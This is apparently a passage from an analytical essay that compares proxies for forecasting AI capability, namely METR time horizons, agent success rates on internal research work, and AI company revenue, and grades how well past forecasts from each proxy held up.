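METR's main trend comes from software and related research tasks. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to existing benchmarks in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, though often with less reliable data. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons in visual computer use, where the model has to look at a screen and click, were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes in visual computer use.

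In some fields, how long a task takes people hardly predicts whether AI will succeed at it. METR found this for questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The formula still produces a time horizon, but one that means little. If β were 0.1, for example, the 80% horizon would be about a millionth of the 50% horizon.

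The measured time horizon also depends on whether a model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Models usually do this, and they do worse when they can't. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's 50% horizon without written reasoning between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because GPT-6 Astra, like Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, solved nearly everything in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute measured about 30 minutes using only mathematics problems.

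A time horizon is specific to the kind of task measured and the way the model was run, and it may not carry over even to other work in the same field. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons on AI companies' own internal work are far shorter than the benchmark trend implies.

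## Task length on real work

Naam relies on figures from inside AI companies, where researchers give agents real work instead of test questions. The most detailed come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished these shares of delegated research tasks without human help:

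| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates at least doubled in seven months, but they are low compared with benchmark results. METR's formula implies that a model with a 27-hour horizon, the longest METR found for a public model in November, would finish a three-hour task 85–90% of the time.

The kind of task mattered even more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models and delivers their answers. The odds of success were 11 times as high for monitoring tasks as for serving tasks, but only 1.6 times as high for tasks of two to four hours as for tasks of four to eight hours. At that rate, a task would have to become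 almost 40 times as long for the odds to fall by a factor of 11.

An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, from September, explains how the company counted successes at that time. An AI classifier judged the outcome of each task, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably removed some work whose quality is hard to judge. OpenAI has since updated its method, so it may have counted successes differently for the November figures.

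The September report also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, so the success rate with help was more than twice the rate without it. A criminal willing to correct an agent now and then could do more with it than one would expect from the November figures.

### Naam's ratios

Naam compares AI models' horizons on companies' own work with the horizons that benchmarks would predict. For the benchmark-based horizon, Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into an estimated METR horizon. For the same models at 80% success, this horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, are 111 and 114 times as long as the internal ones.

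Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI available on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, with the Google data taken from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is consistent with a short internal horizon. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that humans remain involved even where AI is automating parts of the work.

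Twelve minutes seems very short for agents that finish almost half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. A rough calculation shows how both can be true. It applies METR's formula to OpenAI's two bands, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

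The 80% horizon hardly moves because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. This flattens the curve of success rate against task length, so task length has to fall a long way before success reaches 80%. The calculated horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes. It is also consistent with Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success has grown much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predicted.

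But the 80% figures in the table are extrapolations to tasks far shorter than any in the two bands. If agents had finished 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have more than doubled, to 36 minutes, even though the agents had done worse. Data on shorter tasks would make the estimate more stable. The 50% horizon is much closer to the data, and the gap between METR's estimate and the table's is smaller there. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the table's 2.2 hours.

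### Objections to the ratios

One criticism of Naam's comparison is that it uses a converted index instead of a measured horizon, but this seems to make little difference to the ratio of 33. METR's 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly five to seven hours. That is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

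The ratios of 133 and 177 are much less reliable, because 26.7 hours is several times what METR's measurements imply at 80%. Naam's critics have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case the best AI would do better on real work than those two companies' figures show. Anthropic has not published comparable success rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the 26% figure can't be converted into a horizon. Outsiders can't supply those rates either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR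 found most informative.

A second difficulty is that researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change. OpenAI warns that its success rates therefore don't isolate changes in capability. Its September report found a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring, which they also do well. If researchers delegated only serving code, agents would succeed 25% of the time at the rates above. If researchers switched 39% of those tasks to monitoring, agents would succeed 46% of the time with no improvement in the models. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore raise the success rate by nearly as much as it has risen since March.

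The mix of tasks can also hide progress, because people hand over harder work as agents improve. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who submitted at least one task that would take a person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of 2026. OpenAI could separate changes in the mix from real improvement by keeping a fixed sample of delegated tasks and running each new model on it.

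Some delegated tasks may also be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that is really in another team's system, or to get good results from a bad idea. A person would fail too, but the failure still counts against the agent. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks, but only 59% to succeed on half. If more than 20% were impossible at every length, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. This is a good reason to give Naam's 80% ratios less weight than a comparison at 50%.

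METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. In METR's test on its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. OpenAI's bands are based on estimates of human effort. If those estimates are for a researcher who knows the company's code, a task OpenAI counts as 12 minutes might take one of METR's contractors between one and four hours. The ratio of 33 would then shrink to between 2 and 7.

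Which measure of human task time is better depends on what is being forecast. An AI company that wants to replace experienced staff should compare agents with experienced staff. Someone attacking an unfamiliar power grid is more like a contractor who has never seen the code, so METR's longer times may be more appropriate for forecasting such attacks.

### Tests of judgement

In Kinniment and colleagues' tests of judgement, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and designed no AI evaluation that METR's staff considered useful. Both tasks are relevant to automating AI research.

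Developers can't easily use reinforcement learning on tasks where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

The philosophy test is easier to interpret because it compares models with people. The evaluation-design result doesn't show how close the models came to a useful design. METR's staff design evaluations professionally, and many capable engineers might also fail to produce one that the staff would use. The number of useful designs could stay at zero even as the designs improved considerably, and Kinniment and colleagues did find that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

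Researchers at OpenAI described a similar weakness in their daily work. In interviews, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. When asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they said people had come up with them. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

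A time horizon measured on checkable tasks is therefore a poor guide to when AI could run a research programme. It is a better guide to work with an obvious test of success, such as breaking into a computer system, where an agent finds out at once whether a password works.

### When longer tasks are not harder

On METR's tasks and in OpenAI's figures, AI succeeds less often as tasks get longer. But when the Center for AI Safety analyzed the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, it found that each model's success rate was flat or rose slightly with the time professionals had spent on a project.

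A time horizon has no sensible meaning if a model's success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer. If β, the steepness of METR's curve, is zero, a model that succeeds on 16% of short projects also succeeds on 16% of long ones, and the curve never reaches 50%. If success rises with length, meaning the model can do a year's work more easily than a day's, β is negative and the formula gives a length *above* which the model succeeds more than half the time.

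The Center attributes the result to the many things besides length that make a project hard for AI. Transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a professional but is beyond current models. A piece of digital art or code may take a person hours, while a model finishes it in minutes.

Length may still matter within each field. Suppose a benchmark has only coding and music projects, with these invented success rates:

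| Project length | Coding | Music | Mix of projects | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 40% | 8% | 25% coding, 75% music | 16% |
| 40 hours | 20% | 4% | 75% coding, 25% music | 16% |

Quadrupling the length halves the success rate in both fields, but the overall rate stays the same because most of the long projects are in the easier field. Something similar could be happening in the Remote Labor Index. The best model completed only 38 of the index's 240 projects, too few to measure the effect of length separately in many fields.

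So length may be a reasonable scale of difficulty within one kind of work, but it is not a general one.

### Unusually tidy tasks

Even within software, METR's tasks differ from most paid work. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's article in Transformer, builds on five differences that METR itself lists. Programs score the tasks, and agents don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. Agents seldom have to economise on a limited resource, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and little changes unless the agent changes it. An attack on a power grid would differ from METR's tasks in most of these ways, since defenders respond to what they notice and one mistake may alert them.

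METR also rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, because METR accepts that messy tasks are closer to real work. However, models in the original study were improving at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks.

Witkin's other main complaint is that METR's human times are too long. METR recruited its testers mostly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour. It offered bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus, so most people could earn more by working slowly.

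METR did not comment on the article, but it had argued in its original paper that even if its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that can do much of the software work that now takes people days or weeks. Witkin answers that this holds only if the measurements are wrong by the same factor for every task. About a third of the tasks in the larger collection from which METR drew have public solutions, which models may have memorised. Specialists might also reduce the time needed for long tasks much more than for short ones, in which case the horizon has grown more slowly than METR's chart shows.

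One fact Witkin cites suggests the opposite, that the horizon may have grown faster than it appears. In recordings METR watched of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If a ten-minute task contains only five minutes of real work, going from that task to an eight-hour one is a 96-fold increase instead of a 48-fold one.

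OpenAI's agents also do worse on longer tasks, and their success rates have risen quickly, although they are much lower than METR's results would suggest. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

### Errors in level and errors in growth

These criticisms affect a forecast differently. If horizons on real work are always 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, the benchmark overstates their length but shows the correct growth rate. Real-work horizons would then reach any given length a fixed time after benchmark horizons do, and that delay depends on the doubling time.

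An error in the growth rate produces a larger error in longer-range forecasts. Suppose benchmark horizons double every four months and horizons on real work double every eight. Over two years, benchmark horizons would grow 64-fold and horizons on real work eightfold, so a ratio of 33 between them would become 264. A forecaster who corrected only for the original ratio would overestimate horizons on real work by a factor of eight.

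The gap could plausibly widen. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and that their goals can change along the way. Lee expects these complications to matter more as tasks stretch from hours to weeks. If so, a benchmark of long but self-contained tasks would miss more and more of the difficulty.

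The evidence for a large error in level is stronger than the evidence for an error in growth rate. METR's latest doubling time is about 3.6 months, compared with five months at 50% success in the rough calculation from OpenAI's figures. If both rates held, the gap would double about every 13 months. But the five-month figure comes from two dates and a changing set of tasks, so its error could easily account for the difference. The 19-month doubling time at 80% success would cast much more doubt on benchmark forecasts, but it depends on extrapolating a curve far beyond the data.

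## AI company revenue

OpenAI judges whether an agent has finished a researcher's task. Outside customers make a similar judgement when they decide whether to keep paying, and they lose money if they are wrong. Revenue is therefore harder to fake than a benchmark score, which a developer can raise by training a model for that benchmark.

Revenue also has a natural ceiling. The world economy produces very roughly $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so an AI industry that took in most of that would presumably be doing most of the work. Nobody knows how many hours on METR's scale would correspond to AI doing that much.

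An AI company can attract customers for a while by selling below cost, but this seems to explain little of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, on revenue of $17 billion, in the third. Revenue therefore covered about 97% of operating costs even in the worse quarter.

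### How a month becomes a year

Instead of multiplying its latest month by 12, Anthropic uses a more elaborate formula, which Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, takes from the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing:

annualised revenue = 13 × (usage fees in the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

The result for 31 October 2026 was about $81 billion. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage, but the exact split used here is invented. If usage fees were $5.4 billion and subscriptions were $0.9 billion, the formula would give $70.2 billion plus $10.8 billion, or $81 billion. If customers had used 10% more in those four weeks, the result would have been $88 billion.

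Anthropic cautions that the figure is not a forecast, that no third party has verified it, and that holidays can affect it. The figure can also include payments from customers who Anthropic later finds have broken its usage policies, so some of the revenue may come from misuse.

Revenue under standard accounting rules is steadier than annualised revenue but slower to show a change. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion at a yearly rate. Its annualised revenue at the end of that quarter was about $71 billion, because a growing company earns more in September than in July.

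### The record since 2023

OpenAI's figures up to September 2024 and Anthropic's for October 2023 and March 2025 come from media reports that Epoch AI collected. Anthropic's other figures up to May 2026 come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic's July figure comes from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*, and its last two come from Ehsan. OpenAI's 2026 figures come from Fortune (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

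| Date | Anthropic, annualised | OpenAI, annualised |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | – | $0.21 billion |
| October 2023 | $0.1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| January 2024 | $0.087 billion | – |
| September 2024 | – | $4 billion |
| December 2024 | $1 billion | – |
| March 2025 | $1.4 billion | – |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | – |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | – |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | – |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | – |
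| End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | – |
| August 2026 | – | Over $40 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | About $50 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | – |
| End of November 2026 | – | About $50 billion |

The early figures are rough. Taken literally, they show Anthropic's revenue falling between October 2023 and January 2024, which is unlikely. Epoch AI allows for an error of about 30% in each report, but an error of that size hardly matters in a series that has since grown about 800-fold.

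Anthropic's annualised revenue rose ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, and most of that growth came before August. It rose by about a quarter in the three months from the end of July, a pace that would multiply revenue by 2.4 over a year. This rate depends on the months chosen, since the annual multiple was 1.7 at the pace of August and September and almost five at the pace of October.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan. Growth of 47% every quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.6 in a year, well above the pace since July. The quarterly figure is higher because the second quarter includes April, when annualised revenue was only about $30 billion, so part of the third quarter's increase had already happened by June.

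One company's revenue also depends on its rivals. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the weaker third quarter to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with others. When a customer switches from Claude to GPT, both companies' revenue changes but what AI can do does not. OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the same period, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its annualised revenue then stayed flat for two months while Anthropic's jumped. A forecaster interested in AI in general should therefore add the companies' revenues together. The latest figures total about $131 billion.

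### What the totals hide

Adding up companies' AI revenues can count the same money twice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models and sell it computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $20. Under gross accounting, the model's developer records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost. Under net accounting, it records $80 of revenue. If the cloud company also records the full $100, the two companies' combined AI revenue is $200 under gross accounting or $180 under net, although the customer spent only $100.

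Fortune warns that Anthropic and OpenAI may not calculate their figures the same way, so the $131 billion may combine two different quantities. The difference matters less for measuring growth, as long as neither company changes its method and the share of sales each makes through resellers doesn't change rapidly.

Epoch AI avoided most double counting by including only what developers earned from outside customers for their own models. This excluded a lot of revenue. In January 2025, Microsoft was reportedly making $13 billion a year from AI, much of it by selling access to OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's latest figure in the data was $4 billion. Google's accounts had no usable figure, so Epoch AI estimated its revenue from web traffic and app use, assuming that Google earned between a fifth and five times as much per interaction as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

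Falling prices also hide progress. If a company cuts its price by three-quarters and customers use four times as much, revenue stays the same although AI is doing four times the work. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%.

### From revenue to a date

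In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt extrapolated AI company revenue to estimate when AI would account for 20% of US output, or about $6 trillion a year. He assumed that AI companies would take in $20 billion that year, half of it in the United States, and that revenue would keep tripling annually. Each dollar of revenue might correspond to $10 of output, since customers keep much of the benefit. The companies would then need $600 billion of US revenue, 60 times the $10 billion assumed for 2025. At that growth rate, they would reach it in 3.7 years, in early or mid-2029.

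Greenblatt expected growth to slow, and put the chance of reaching this point before 2030 at perhaps 35%. The multiplier of 10 is also a guess, and with a multiplier between 3 and 5, the date would be up to about a year later.

If half of today's $131 billion in revenue comes from the United States, US revenue has to grow about ninefold to reach $600 billion. If it triples every year, that will take two years, until the end of 2028. At Anthropic's pace since July, 2.4 times a year, it will take until mid-2029.

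*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a more ambitious version, which extends the trend until AI revenue is most of world output. It starts from revenue of about $20 billion in December 2025, growing 4.1 times a year. If world output is about $100 trillion, revenue would pass half of it in mid-2031. Starting instead from the current $131 billion gives early 2031. The date changes little, even though revenue is nearly twice what the trend implied for late 2026, because revenue growing at that rate doubles about every six months.

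The forecaster Thomas Larsen based a forecast on the revenue of Anthropic alone, which had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to roughly $10 billion at the end of 2025. Larsen proposed that the leading company's annual revenue would be between $100 billion and $10 trillion when human-level AI arrives, defined as the point when removing the AIs would slow AI research more than removing the humans. If tenfold growth continued, human-level AI would arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

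Larsen's dates hardly change with the October figure, because Anthropic has kept up with the trend over the year as a whole. They change enormously with the growth rate:

| Growth from $81 billion in October 2026 | Reaches $100 billion | Reaches $1 trillion | Reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 2.4 times a year | January 2027 | 2029 | 2032 |
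| 140% a year, falling by a third with each doubling of revenue | January 2027 | 2031 | 2044 |
| 140% a year, falling by half with each doubling of revenue | January 2027 | About 2034 | About 2090 |

The last two rows use a pattern seen in ordinary software companies. Once their revenue passes $50 million, their growth rate tends to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles, according to data from the investor ICONIQ cited in *the tables have turned on ai sceptics*. OpenAI and Anthropic have not followed this pattern so far. Both kept growing by more than 100% a year at several billion dollars of revenue, which is close to unprecedented. They may break the pattern again, but Anthropic warns that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

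Greenblatt was responding to Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, who had used revenue to argue for longer timelines. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, or until about 2045. Anthropic's revenue would reach $10 trillion in that year if it grew by an average of 30% a year. That would be a severe slowdown from today, but it is close to the third row of the table, where growth fades no faster than at the more durable software companies. Current revenue therefore doesn't rule out Erdil's forecast, even though it has grown much faster than 30% a year since he made it.

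Limited computing power is a more specific reason to expect revenue growth to slow. If a company's revenue grows tenfold in a year while its computing power triples, its revenue per unit of computing power has to more than triple, and two such years in a row would require an elevenfold increase. A company can do this for a while by moving chips from research to serving customers or by charging more, but it eventually runs out of chips to move. Anthropic already blames its third-quarter loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts.

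Anthropic is nevertheless planning for much more growth. Nolan reports that it has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such spending. The commitments show that Anthropic's managers expect revenue on that scale, and they know more about its future models than outsiders do. But they could be wrong, and even annual revenue of $500 billion would be only a twentieth of Larsen's upper figure.

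### The charge of circularity

Critics have called Larsen's argument circular. If a company could take in $10 trillion a year only with human-level AI, anyone who assumes it will do so by 2028 has already assumed that human-level AI will exist by then. One critic compared this to arguing that a puppy that has doubled in size in a few weeks must be a mutant, because on that trend it will soon be as big as a house, and only a mutant could be that big.

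Defenders answered that people expect puppies to stop growing because they have seen other dogs, whereas AI could in principle do all the work in the economy. They argued that anyone who rejects the conclusion should therefore explain why revenue will stop growing. Another defender suggested dropping the term "human-level AI" and claiming only that Claude will take over large parts of the economy within a few years if growth continues. The critic accepted this version.

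The critic seems right that a forecast of revenue can't be separate evidence about AI. Someone who thinks human-level AI is 20 years away, and that $10 trillion in revenue requires it, will also think $10 trillion is at least 20 years away. But revenue that companies have already earned can be evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. She thinks Anthropic had a 60% chance of reaching $81 billion by now if human-level AI is that close, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The $81 billion triples her odds from 1:9 to 1:3, which raises her probability to 25%. A forecaster who thinks ordinary chatbots and coding agents would have earned this much anyway should hardly change her estimate.

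Larsen's range has problems at both ends. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota over $300 billion, so a company can take in $100 billion without anything close to human-level AI. One counterargument is that Walmart grows mostly by taking a larger share of what people already buy, whereas AI companies are selling something new. Still, Anthropic could pass $100 billion within weeks, and few people would say that human-level AI became likely at that point.

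Even with very high revenue, AI could still lack important abilities. The world already spends trillions on engineering, medical and legal advice, and an AI that excelled at giving it could earn a large part of that money without being able to do skilled manual work or improve AI research. Larsen's supporters concede that systems only slightly better than today's might reach $10 trillion in revenue after spreading for another decade, but they think this could not happen by 2029 because firms would not have had time to build products and reorganise around them. On this view, the speed at which revenue reaches $10 trillion is a better indicator of capability than the amount itself.

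### Revenue or a model of progress

Some forecasters prefer to model AI progress directly, using computing power, research effort and time horizons, and think revenue adds much less. They point out that anyone extending a revenue trend has to choose whose revenue to use, and that a chipmaker's gives a different date from OpenAI's. The forecaster also has to decide how fast growth will slow, and the record of other companies is little help because none has ever grown to the size of the world economy. The forecaster therefore has to think about what future AI will be able to do, which the revenue trend was supposed to help predict.

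Revenue is harder to game than a benchmark, though this is more true of audited revenue than of annualised figures, which a company can raise by announcing them after a busy month. Supporters of revenue as a proxy also argue that it has a clearer threshold, but that depends on which capability is being forecast. The size of the economy is a reasonable threshold for AI that does most human work, but it doesn't help a forecaster estimate how much revenue to expect when AI can shut down a power grid.

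*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats revenue as "nonzero evidence" because every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off but AI might not. That seems about right. Revenue is a useful check on a model of AI progress. If the model implies that AI can already do a large share of office work, but customers are paying almost nothing for it, something is probably wrong with the model.

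### When revenue lags and when it leads

Revenue lags behind capability when firms are slow to adopt AI, as payroll departments seem to be. It also lags when a company keeps its best model to itself. An unreleased model earns nothing, and one that speeds up the company's own research may even reduce revenue for a time by using chips that could have served customers. The gap could become large. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, so the company's most important use of its models may be one that no customer pays for. The problem is milder at Google. Epoch AI left out any extra search revenue from Google's AI summaries, and thought that such internal value might be much larger than what Google earned from selling its models.

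Revenue is least informative for models with freely downloadable weights. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that Meta had about as many AI chips as the leading developers but earned far less from its language models, because anyone could download and run them without paying Meta. A criminal who runs such a model on rented machines adds nothing to any developer's revenue. This is a serious gap for forecasts of misuse, because the developer can't monitor the use of a downloaded model or withdraw it.

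But revenue can also grow faster than capability. More people may start to use the same systems, or a company may raise its prices or move chips from research to serving customers. Anthropic charges mostly by the token, a small chunk of text, so it earns more when a model uses more tokens to do the same task. During the pandemic, Zoom's and Moderna's revenue briefly grew at rates comparable to Anthropic's because demand surged, and their growth then collapsed.

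Anthropic's customer numbers give some idea of how much revenue growth depends on adoption by more firms. Ehsan reports that customers paying at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, about 12.5-fold. Quarterly revenue rose 12.3-fold over the same year. Total quarterly revenue, including revenue from smaller customers, was therefore roughly $1.4 million per large customer at both the start and end of the year, so the growth came from more firms buying rather than from each firm buying more.

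The models may have improved. Many of the new customers probably signed up because the models had become good enough for their work, and price cuts may have hidden an increase in use by each firm. Forecasters cannot use the accounts to separate these explanations. To find out whether a new model can do something its predecessor could not, they have to test both models on the same task.

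## How past forecasts from each proxy turned out

The remote-work share and exposure scores don't come with dates, so they can't turn out early or late and can be judged only by how well they rank occupations. Forecasters have made dated predictions about benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue, and many of those from 2025 and early 2026 can now be compared with what happened.

The proxies are measured in different units, so an error of 62 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark can't be compared with an error of $10 billion in revenue, but errors in time can be compared across proxies. If a forecaster expected AI to reach some level in December and it got there in April of the same year, the forecast was eight months too late.

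### Todd's scoring

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Some come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. Ordinary expert surveys can suffer from selection bias and the way questions are framed. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the panel tries to improve on them by questioning the same people repeatedly to see who changes their mind and when.

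Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that things they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had about $100 billion by July. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it scored 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that. The revenue forecast was at least five months too slow, the programming forecast more than a year, and the mathematics forecast more than three years.

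Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts assumed a rate about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also read percentages too literally, and now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Suppose a model solves 10% of a benchmark's problems and the odds of success double every four months. The score will be 18% after four months, 47% after a year and 88% after two years. A forecaster who extends the first four months in a straight line will expect about 35% after a year and 59% after two. The straight line is a reasonable guide for a few months, but after two years its forecast is about 29 points too low.

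Todd published the scores in October, which makes forecasters look more pessimistic about AI progress than they were. A December forecast can be proved too low as soon as AI passes it, but can't be proved too high until December. Todd's own median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, is probably too high, since OpenAI and Anthropic were at about $131 billion in their latest figures. But the FrontierMath error is far too large for this timing to explain.

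The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set with a million-dollar prize for each. Their median guess was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, partly from a belief that new insights would be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers.

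These errors don't show that forecasters underestimated AI equally in every field. A computer can check answers to FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, and to most of the tests on which Epoch AI found progress speeding up. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but it had only about a year of earlier data and could easily have missed one.

### Grading *AI 2027*

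Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described the next few years as a story with many numbers in it. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), later checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They express each result as a pace, where 100% means that events kept up with the scenario. For example, the scenario predicted that an AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so events moved at about a third of the scenario's pace on this prediction.

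They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and raised it to about 75% in July as more data came in. The February figure averages over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75% from the same data, and the median prediction was at 84%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%.

The scenario did worst on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated the score, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%. Revenue grew slightly faster than the scenario predicted, with OpenAI at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The gap was much larger by September 2026, when Todd notes that the scenario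 gave the largest AI company $38 billion and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion (or $71 billion by the end of the month, on Anthropic's own figures).

The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve counts as the forecast. METR's 80% horizon grew at 104% of the pace implied by the scenario's underlying model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph that accompanied the scenario, which contained an error. Both figures are for benchmark tasks. Naam found that the scenario's horizons were over 100 times as long as those on OpenAI's and Google's internal work, so a forecast that matches the pace of the proxy can still be far off for the work the proxy is meant to represent.

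A pace below 100% does not by itself mean the forecast failed, because the authors thought events were more likely to run behind the scenario than ahead of it. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that can do nearly everything people can, but their median dates were later.

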